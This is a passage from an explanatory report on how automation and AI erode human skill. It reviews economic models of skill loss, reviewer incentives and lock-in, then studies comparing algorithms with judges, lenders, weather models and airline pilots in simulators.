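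Skill loss also undermines the compromise in which people handle only the 10 percent of cases that a screening program flags. With fully skilled people, this arrangement gained society $50,000 a year. If their catch rate drops by a tenth because they see fewer cases, it loses society $10,000 a year.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that imply unused cognitive skills halve within weeks or months. If skill halved every six months, the staff would be worse than the machine within a year. On the other hand, skill may level off instead of fading towards zero. If experienced staff never fell below 45 percent, they would never become worse than the machine, and the firm could correct its mistake at any time until they retired.

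### Managers who leave before the skill does

A firm that foresees the loss of skill may still automate. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses what share u of a person's work to give to AI. If the person has skill S, output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where α is what the AI adds whoever uses it, β is how far the result depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects the fact that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill drifts towards (1 − u) times the person's full potential, so someone who gives half of the work to AI ends up with half of the skill she could have had.

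Suppose potential, α, β and γ all equal 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 30 percent a year, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent. Her best choice is to give AI one eighth of the work. Output rises by 11 percent at once, then falls as skill fades, and settles 1.6 percent below where it started. She accepts this foreseen loss because several years of higher output are worth more to her than a small permanent loss later.

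Caosun and Aral see no welfare problem if the person who decides how much work to give AI is also the one whose skill fades. The trap in their title arises when somebody else decides. In one of their examples, a manager with a three-year horizon gives AI 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14 percent. The manager benefits from the early gains and then leaves the worker with weaker skills. If their horizons differ enough, the worker ends up worse off than if the firm had never bought the AI. The same happens if she values her skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job.

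Beginners are the most at risk. When β is low enough that AI helps weak workers much more than strong ones, the model has a tipping point in skill. Workers below it rely on AI, lose skill, and then rely on AI more, until they have no skill left. Workers above it use little AI and reach their full potential. A slightly more impatient manager raises the tipping point and can push a promising junior below it.

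Caosun and Aral's formula probably links skill too strictly to AI use. It implies that airline pilots, who leave an estimated 90 percent of flight time to automation, would keep a tenth of their potential skill. But pilots practise in simulators and still fly many of the demanding minutes around take-off and landing by hand, so which tenth of the work people keep must matter a great deal. Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI never builds skill, and acknowledge that their results don't apply where it does.

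### Beginners, careers and mentors

Automation can also discourage people from entering a trade. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model an economy where people work for two periods. In the modern sector, they must do junior tasks when young to qualify for senior tasks when old, while the traditional sector requires no experience. A machine that does junior work lowers junior pay to the cost of the machine, and raises senior pay because seniors have cheaper help.

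Suppose juniors earn 0.40 and seniors 0.60 before the machine arrives. In the model, a machine that is 10 percent cheaper than a junior cuts junior pay to 0.36 and raises senior pay to about 0.64. Pay over the whole career goes up slightly, but more of it comes late. To a young person who values a dollar of later pay at 80 cents, the career was worth 0.880 and is now worth 0.875. Fewer people enter, and fewer become experts. A machine that halves the cost of junior work raises the value of the career to about 0.96, and more people enter. (These sums hold the interest rate fixed.)

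Asriyan and colleagues therefore find that so-so automation of junior work lowers output in the long run, while sufficiently productive automation raises it. The fall in output does not depend on a market failure. Everyone in the model foresees the effects and can borrow freely, and any policy that prevented the fall would hurt someone, because people who are already senior gain from the change. In US Census data, industries where automation mainly affected junior jobs later lost more employment than others. This supports their account of career choice, though a fall in employment does not measure lost skill.

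Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies whom novices learn tacit knowledge from. This is know-how that people can't fully write down, such as a banker's sense that a set of accounts contains an anomaly the standard checks would miss. Ide assumes that a novice picks it up by working beside an expert, and later has exactly that expert's skill. Novices can offer only their labour in return, and wages can't fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

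Each expert needs N tasks done, of which machines do I and novices do the other N − I. When machines take over a further Δ tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices find work with weaker experts and learn less. Output jumps at first, because machines outperform novices and because experts who previously had no staff can now hire. Growth then slows from a factor of (N − I)^θ per period to (N − I − Δ)^θ, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

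Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, Δ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. Output rises by 68 percent on adoption and drops just below the no-automation path three periods later. If a period is ten years, as his discount factor suggests, annual growth falls from about 2.7 percent to 0.9 percent. The example isn't a forecast for any real economy.

In Ide's model, skill can be lost without a fall in the number of entry-level jobs, so statistics on junior hiring could miss the loss. The loss occurs only if automation doesn't let top experts take on more projects. If machines save enough supervision time, the best experts end up with more novices in total and growth speeds up. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI favours displacement. He cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting it cut junior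 employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. He notes, however, that nobody has yet tracked where the missing juniors went.

### Shared knowledge and the data that machines learn from

Skill also benefits people who never meet the skilled worker. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. A doctor, for instance, needs to know both medicine and the patient. Someone who works to understand her own situation also adds a little to the community's general knowledge.

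AI agents that give accurate advice on particular cases reduce the reason to make that effort. Less effort produces less new general knowledge, and having less general knowledge makes effort even less rewarding. If people's effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off.

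Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society may want to regulate the information AI gives, to limit how accurate its advice is. This is hard to accept in medicine, where patients would get worse advice today to protect knowledge that might be lost later, and a regulator would need to know where the threshold lies. The limit would also be pointless if AI systems could add to general knowledge themselves, because the result assumes that this knowledge comes from human effort. Their other conclusion, that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, seems much safer. Reports from airline pilots about how they averted trouble would be an example.

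Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, criticizes Acemoglu and colleagues for taking the quality of AI as given, and instead makes it depend on what workers do. In his model, workers try to match their actions to conditions that keep drifting, so old knowledge goes out of date even if nobody forgets anything. Workers learn much more about current conditions by doing the work themselves than by delegating it. The AI learns from a record of everyone's past actions, and a worker who delegates adds an action that mostly repeats what is already there. She benefits from the AI, but the harm from a less informative record is spread over everyone, so workers use AI too much.

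Cai fits the model to wages and job turnover from before AI. In the model, workers split into experts and a low-skill group that depends entirely on AI and can't recover within a career. If all newcomers start at the bottom, average AI use is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a planner who cared about the shared record would choose 0.39. In the long run the planner's economy is about 12 percent better off, but this overstates the case for intervention, because the gain shrinks to about 0.3 percent once Cai counts the years of low output while people relearn. Even the planner doesn't try to rebuild the skills of the least skilled workers, because relearning would take them too long.

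Cai finds that better AI would not solve this problem. If AI became twenty times as efficient at learning from data, average use would rise to 0.99 and the planner's long-run advantage would grow to about 37 percent, because processing cannot recover information that nobody generated. He accepts that the argument is weaker where outcomes are easy to verify. His examples are games, formal mathematics and protein structure, where AI has advanced through its own practice.

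Machines can learn from some rare, costly cases but often not from others. A crash or a cracked weld enters the records whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a machine can learn from it. An averted accident usually leaves no record, and once machines have taken over, there may be nobody left to avert accidents in a way that a machine could copy.

### Lock-in after a period of low prices

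A temporary discount can have permanent effects when skill fades. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population whose members work either unaided or with AI and tend to copy others who are doing better. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 without it. Work with AI has a fixed value b, whoever does it.

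A population of experts adopts AI only if b is greater than 1. Without skill erosion, it would return to unaided work as soon as b fell below 1. With erosion, someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, earns little, and tends to go back to AI before she has relearned enough for others to copy her. At Lambiotte's standard settings, the population returns to unaided work only if b falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, universal AI use and universal expertise are both stable, and which one prevails depends on the population's history.

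Lambiotte then simulates a period of low prices. People occasionally switch at random, which narrows the range of b with two stable states to between 0.48 and 0.82. He starts with b at 0.6, where most people work unaided, raises it to 1.2 for the period of low prices, and then returns it to 0.6. If the period lasts 15 units of time or less, the population recovers. If it lasts 17 or more, the population keeps using AI in every run, although experts would produce two thirds more than AI users do. The threshold is roughly four months if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week.

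When people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning to unaided work rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller fall in the value of AI is enough to bring them back. Faster forgetting doesn't change that threshold, but a shorter discount is then enough to lock people in. Skill held by someone still working unaided contributes about three times as much to a population's return as the same amount held by an AI user, so the population's average skill is a poor guide to whether it can return.

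Frigerio and colleagues reach similar results in a closely related model, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it because it all looks alike. This loss of value discourages adoption. They find that more varied AI output weakens this effect and makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

Both models assume that people imitate others based on what those others earn, without considering what they themselves could earn after retraining. Neither model is fitted to data on actual adoption. A firm can consider the returns to retraining, and the firm in the worked example would find going back profitable if it is patient. Lock-in of this kind therefore seems more likely among freelancers and students than in a large company with a training department, unless the company's managers are as short-sighted as Caosun and Aral fear.

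### Paying people to stay alert

Many firms plan to keep a person watching the machine. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, describe a "contracting paradox" in which paying someone to look for the machine's errors costs more as those errors become rarer.

The more reliable the machine is, the larger the bonus a firm must offer to keep a reviewer alert. Suppose a reviewer would need $10,000 to make up for the effort of staying alert for a year, and that an alert reviewer catches every error. The firm can't see whether he is alert, so it pays him a bonus for each year without a disaster. If the machine makes a serious error in half of all years, an idle reviewer still gets the bonus half the time. Alertness raises his chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20,000. If the machine makes a serious error in 5 percent of years, alertness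 raises his chance by only 5 points, and the bonus has to be at least $200,000.

With errors that cost $2 million, alertness in the second case is worth $100,000 a year. That is ten times what it costs the reviewer but only half of the bonus, so the firm does without. In general the firm pays for alertness only if the chance of an error is above about 7 percent a year, while alertness is worth having whenever that chance is above 0.5 percent. A safer machine can thus leave a firm with no effective human check. (The sums assume that the firm can't recover the bonus by cutting the reviewer's basic pay.)

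Firms can avoid the paradox by observing alertness directly. For example, airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans, so screeners often have something to catch and employers can score how well they do. Planted errors also give workers practice, but like simulators, they can't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

### What would show which model is right

The models differ in what researchers should expect to find, and most of their predictions are within reach of ordinary data.

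| Model | Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | Managers on short-term bonuses use more AI, and their staff do worse without it | Bonus periods assigned at random; unaided tests every six months |
| Asriyan and colleagues | Industries shrink more when machines take junior work than when they take senior work | Employment by industry and age, already consistent with the prediction |
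| Ide | Juniors move from leading experts to weaker ones, even if total junior hiring holds steady | Records of who trained under whom |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | As AI advice gets more accurate, people contribute less to shared knowledge | Contributions to forums, journals and incident reports |
| Cai | Skill within a single job splits into a high group and a low group | Unaided test scores for everyone in one occupation |
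| Lambiotte | Short discounts leave no trace, while long ones raise AI use permanently | Usage before, during and after price changes |
| Bastani and Cachon | Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, unless pay rises steeply | Planted errors at different rates |

Cai cites one piece of evidence on shared knowledge, a 25 percent fall in weekly contributions to the programming forum Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT. The fall fits both his model and that of Acemoglu and colleagues. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that programmers stopped posting easy questions, so researchers would need to check whether difficult and novel contributions fell too.

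### Will anyone still need the skill?

All these arguments are weaker if machines soon become good enough that nobody needs the lost skill. Caosun and Aral accept that if the AI working alone produces more than the person could at full potential, output will be higher than before even if she loses all her skill.

In the worked example, the machine becomes the right choice even against fully practised staff once it catches 35 percent of rare cases. If it starts at 20 percent and gains five percentage points a year, it reaches that level in three years, and automating too early costs $600,000 in total. The staff's skill fades in the meantime, but this adds no cost because the firm never has a reason to go back to using staff. If the machine gains only one point a year, it takes 15 years and the total cost is $2.4 million. By then the staff who could have done better are long out of practice,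 and many will have retired.

Machines may well improve quickly, because a supplier that serves a hundred such firms could learn from a hundred rare cases a year, while the staff at any one firm see only one. Even when a machine doesn't improve, using it need not weaken people's skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which pupils who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. But a calculator is as reliable on rare sums as on common ones, so the pupils never needed their skill to catch its errors. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about whether skills fade than about the consequences if they do.

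Pooling records does little for cases that no firm has recorded, and these may be the hardest for a machine. They are hard for people as well, because staff who meet one rare case a year get almost none of the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for intuition. The models assume that ordinary work maintains the skill needed in rare cases. This is plausible for a pilot, who judges speed and distance on every approach, but less so for a clerk whose routine files look nothing like a sophisticated fraud. Where ordinary work teaches little about rare cases, a firm could automate that work and maintain the skill with drills, which would probably cost much less than the machine saves.

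However the machine develops, a firm can avoid misleading comparisons later if it tests its staff on rare cases before automating and keeps the results. The firm in the worked example would then judge the machine each year against the 60 percent its staff once achieved. It might still keep the machine, but it would know how much skill it had lost and roughly what regaining it would cost.

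## Direct comparisons of algorithms with human judgment

In the worked example, people catch 60 percent of the rare costly cases and the machine catches 20 percent. Those numbers are invented, and real machines may not be worse than people. Psychologists have tested clinicians against statistical formulas since Meehl's time, and economists have more recently compared people with algorithms in firms, courts and banks.

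### Formulas and clinicians

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a large review that supported Meehl's finding. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and the clinician did so in 6 to 16 percent. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the patient, even though that is where one would expect a person to notice a broken leg. Grove and Meehl attributed the few studies in which clinicians did better to chance and to the extra information those clinicians had.

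These studies compared the clinician's judgment with the formula's. Most firms and courts that use algorithms instead let a person see the recommendation and override it. In principle, this could work better than either alone, because the person would accept the algorithm's answer on ordinary cases and override it on unusual ones.

### How to judge an override

An override is worthwhile only if it leads to a better outcome than the recommendation would have, and usually nobody sees what the recommendation would have led to. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge keeps him in jail, no one learns whether he would have committed a crime. Lenders never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Accident records likewise omit the accidents that pilots avert.

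People also choose which cases to override, and they tend to choose unusual ones, so comparing the overridden cases with the rest cannot show whether the overrides were good decisions. Suppose a lender's staff approve 100 applicants whom its credit model rejected, and 12 percent of them default, against 5 percent of the applicants the model accepted. If the rejected applicants as a group would have defaulted at a rate of 20 percent, the staff chose safer applicants than the average in that group. They may still have been wrong to lend to any of them, if a loan with a 12 percent chance of default loses money. Researchers therefore look for settings in which chance, or something close to it, decides who judges a case or who may override the algorithm.

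*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with locations that did not have it yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers could overrule the test, and among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled it more often made worse hires. Some applicants with good scores lost out to weaker scorers but got a job at the same location later, and they stayed longer than the people hired ahead of them. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, though, and managers may have valued something it leaves out.

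*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts that used a data-driven tool to decide what to stock. Allowing merchants to overrule the tool reduced profit by about 6 percent overall. Overrides reduced profit on mature products, which had long sales histories for the tool to use, but increased it on products with less past data whose sales were still growing, probably because merchants knew things about demand that the data did not yet reflect.

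### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges override an algorithm in bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there must release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, meaning a failure to appear in court or a new arrest. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges often override it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

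A fair test has to hold the release rate fixed, since any judge can reduce misconduct by jailing more people. If a judge releases 75 percent of defendants, the algorithm would release the 75 percent with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those people, so their outcomes are missing. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so other judges released people much like them.

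Suppose that, among defendants below the cutoff score, judges who release 80 percent see a misconduct rate of 10 percent, and judges who release 90 percent see 11 percent. Extending that trend to 100 percent suggests a rate of 12 percent if all of them were released, as they would be under the algorithm. If the people one judge released have a misconduct rate of 14 percent, her overrides made things worse.

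On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, at the judges' existing release rates. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the algorithm's advantage is not confined to missed court dates.

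The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They resembled the others in demographics, politics and years on the bench, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They used the recorded facts much as the weaker judges did, so their advantage seems to come from information the algorithm lacks. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

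So real broken-leg cues do occur in bail hearings, but most judges cannot tell them from false ones. A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the algorithm could not pick them by seniority. It would need this kind of analysis of past decisions, which depends on near-random assignment of cases to judges and on outcomes that become known fairly soon. Bad overrides harm both defendants who are jailed needlessly and victims of crime. A judge gets no feedback on the people she detains, so she could repeat the same mistake for her whole career.

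The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues cite is also mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did not correspond to any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

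All of these studies count only the overrides that people were willing to make. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by making a release easier to defend if the algorithm endorsed it. A judge who notices a real warning sign may then keep quiet about it, and studies of overrides would miss this.

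### Lending

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed 140,000 car loan applications, each randomly assigned to a human underwriter or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit. They also defaulted 6.8 percent less often, despite carrying higher interest rates, which make a loan harder to repay.

Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, where any human advantage in anticipating trouble should have appeared. The gap was widest near approval thresholds, where the underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Part of the algorithm's advantage is therefore probably that it has no incentive to bend rules, which helps the lender but is not foresight.

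This is strong evidence against the idea that people are generally better at hard cases, but weaker evidence about disasters. If one application in 100,000 were a costly case, as in the worked example, the whole experiment would contain only one or two.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether human judgment can improve a credit model rather than replace it. Lenders that choose to rely on discretion also tend to adopt pay schemes and norms that suit it, so simply comparing lenders would not isolate the effect of discretion. They therefore studied 428 lenders that relied on a machine-generated credit model and randomly gave some of them a way to adjust it with their own judgment. These adjustments improved credit outcomes, unlike most overrides by hiring managers and judges. One possible reason is that a lender that adjusts the model badly loses its own money and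 finds out when the customer fails to pay.

Most of what lenders know beyond the model is soft information, which is hard to put into numbers and pass on. A loan officer may notice that an applicant is vague about where his income comes from. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) estimates the value of such information by comparing loan officers whose bank gave them incentives to bring in new business with officers who had no such incentives. The officers with incentives made 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. Their borrowers looked no different on paper, but the default rate was 24 percent higher, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

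No machine had replaced these officers. The bank had paid them for something it could count, and they gave less attention to the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Larger loans are harder to repay, so neglected soft information may not explain all of the extra defaults. But the default model's failure suggests that its accuracy had depended on the officers' screening.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found the same dependence across a whole market. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores. At first the loan officer meets them and turns away 30 who seem unreliable. Of the 70 who get loans, 8 percent default, so a model fitted to the records predicts 8 percent for that score. Later the lender starts selling its loans to investors, who see only the score and a few other figures. The officer's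 impressions no longer affect the price, so he stops forming them, and all 100 applicants get loans. If the 30 he would have turned away default at a rate of 30 percent, the overall default rate is 14.6 percent, while the model still predicts 8 percent.

Rajan and colleagues studied subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, issued between 1997 and 2006 and then securitized, or pooled and sold to investors. As securitization increased, lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. The interest rate on a loan, which had once reflected everything the lender knew about the borrower, became a worse predictor of default. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a default model to a period of low securitization and applied it to a period of high securitization, where it underpredicted defaults, particularly among borrowers for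 whom soft information is more valuable.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether markets discard judgment that nobody measures, and it finds that they do. A lender that sells a loan soon after making it has a φ close to zero, and investors could not see careful screening, so they could not pay more for it. There are two reasons for caution. First, house prices fell sharply towards the end of the decade, which would have made defaults harder for any model to predict, and the borrowers for whom soft information mattered most may also have been the most exposed to the fall. Second, lenders dropped the information because they could sell the loans. Automation mattered less directly, since investors would hardly have bought thousands of mortgages from strangers without statistical models to value them.

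Investors bore much of the loss, together with borrowers who lost their homes. The models' errors became obvious only from August 2007, after lending standards had been slipping for years. The market for subprime securities then collapsed, which ended the practice but did not bring back the old screening. Later US rules required mortgage lenders to verify that borrowers could repay, but lenders do this with documents such as payslips and tax returns, and still don't record a loan officer's impressions.

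These findings are compatible with the car-loan experiment. An algorithm can beat human underwriters today even if some of its accuracy depends on what people did when its data were collected. The experiment compared the two while both were at work, so it could not show how the algorithm would perform ten years after every lender had dismissed its underwriters, when dealers and borrowers had learned which information the algorithm uses. People can be manipulated too, and the underwriters in the experiment did worst where the temptation was greatest.

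### Weather forecasts of extremes

Weather forecasting is a clearer case because forecasts can be checked within days. Established forecasts already come from computer models, which use physics to calculate how the atmosphere will evolve and need a supercomputer to run. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. They are now often more accurate on average than the physics-based models.

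In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether this accuracy extends to unprecedented weather. The final version appeared in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed at a location broke its 1979 to 2017 record for that calendar month. The AI models had trained on those same years. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

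Most of the AI models beat HRES over all days, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each place had a ceiling that the forecasts rarely exceeded. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, probably because they had learned from the same data. This supports the assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model that a machine and its automated checker will share their mistakes.

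If forecasts are judged only on days when a record fell, someone who predicted a record every day would do very well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined cases in which the forecast itself was above the old record, and HRES still did better. In a May 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of them called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

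Two studies from October 2026 complicate this. In one, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both missed records and false alarms for 2022. Their results for heat records follow.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
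| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES caught 531 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora, a Microsoft model, caught 268 and raised 112. HRES is therefore the better source of warnings if missing a record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms, and otherwise Aurora is. Heatwaves kill people, and a needless warning mostly causes inconvenience, so for public warnings a miss probably does far more harm than 3.3 false alarms. Yet the measure on which the AI models did best penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and other measures ranked the models differently.

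Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information a forecast contains from how well its numbers are scaled. The models' forecasts all contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models was in the scaling, because AI models usually learn by minimising average error, which rewards forecasts that avoid extremes. If there is a 10 percent chance of 42 degrees and a 90 percent chance of 34, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 34.8. People who saw only that number would not prepare for 42, even though the model may have detected the risk.

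A forecast that gives probabilities avoids this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics runs on heat over land in 2022. Both AI systems produce dozens of possible outcomes for each forecast. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than anything in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI systems. Heat records occurred about 48 percent more often than the physics ensemble implied, while the AI probabilities were within a few percent of the true frequency.

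Forecasting centres usually correct a physics ensemble statistically before they use it, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version. It missed as few records as the AI systems, but it predicted too many records and its probabilities were less accurate overall. The AI systems lost much of their advantage when the forecasts were checked against one widely used reconstruction of past weather, and they did worse than the physics ensemble on records at some times of day. They did better again when the forecasts were checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but still missed 50 to 52 percent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble.

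The 2025 result holds for AI models that issue a single number, when missing a record is much worse than a false alarm. It does not hold for heat if forecasters use probabilistic systems. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and did not settle whether AI can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. Wind looks harder than heat. The single-number AI models missed more than 90 percent of wind records in 2022, while HRES missed 62 percent, and Biegert and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models persistently underestimated the strength of cyclones.

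The public bears the loss from a missed extreme, much as investors did with subprime loans, but researchers found the weakness far sooner. Public archives hold both the forecasts and the weather that followed, so anyone can compare them, and Wessel and colleagues published their test of probabilistic systems little more than a year after the first large test of records. Forecasters also haven't had to reverse a decision to adopt AI, because they are adding AI models to the physics models instead of replacing them. Most AI models still need physics-based systems to supply their starting conditions, so a centre that closed its physics model to save money would also degrade its AI forecasts, just as lenders undermined their default models when they stopped screening borrowers.

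### Work that is hard to check

Weather forecasts are among the easiest judgments to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They describe this as a first result and plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, so it could soon be out of date.

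If the chasm is real, the studies described above make algorithms look better than they are, because each concerns an outcome that somebody eventually recorded, such as a default, an arrest, a resignation or a temperature. Algorithms learn from these records, and researchers need them to compare algorithms with people. Nobody has a similar record of the questions an experienced engineer thought to ask before a design went wrong, so it is hard to train an algorithm on such questions or to study how well it handles them.

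People are not necessarily better at open-ended work. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include quick, clear feedback, and human experts get little of it in such work. A firm that hands this work to a machine may be giving up real foresight, or only confident judgments that never predicted anything. It would know exactly how much it had saved on wages, but without a record of outcomes it would have trouble telling which of the two it had lost.

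## Tests of people's skill after working with automation

The most direct way to find out whether people have kept a skill is to watch them work without the machine. If they do badly, they may have lost the skill, which practice can restore. They may never have learned it, because the machine was already doing the work when they started, and so need different training. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort because they are used to help, in which case they may need only a reason to concentrate. Most studies cannot distinguish these explanations because they lack a measurement from before the machine arrived, a comparison group that worked without it, or both.

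### Airline pilots with the automation switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and directs the aircraft along it. They flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out the pilots' requests but did not point out their mistakes.

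To test hand control, the researchers compared three settings: the automation flew, pilots moved the controls themselves while following a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), or pilots flew from the basic instruments alone. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the pointer reached the end of its scale.

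The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. During the arrival, they missed one of 48 altitude assignments with full automation and five of 48 in each of the hand-flown settings, a difference that could be due to chance. The few who drifted off the radio beams leading to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots who once learned these skills well retain them reasonably well with little practice.

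A study this small could miss a real increase in errors, however, and there was one clear exception. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busy few minutes, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown setting and two of 32 in the other. (The paper is inconsistent about which. Its table lists the worse result under flying without the flight director, and its text describes the opposite.)

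Pilots did much worse at navigation. With the flight management computer off, they had to find their way using charts and radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment and reach the beacon, but only one finished the task without an error. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final course to the runway, and another three misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by three nautical miles or more. Three descended below the lowest permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

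Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to pilots not checking the chart regularly, not working out where they were and not deciding what had to happen next. Deciding what has to happen next is close to what Endsley calls projection. The pilots could still steer, but they no longer reliably thought ahead.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them.

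| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew until the stall warning went off |

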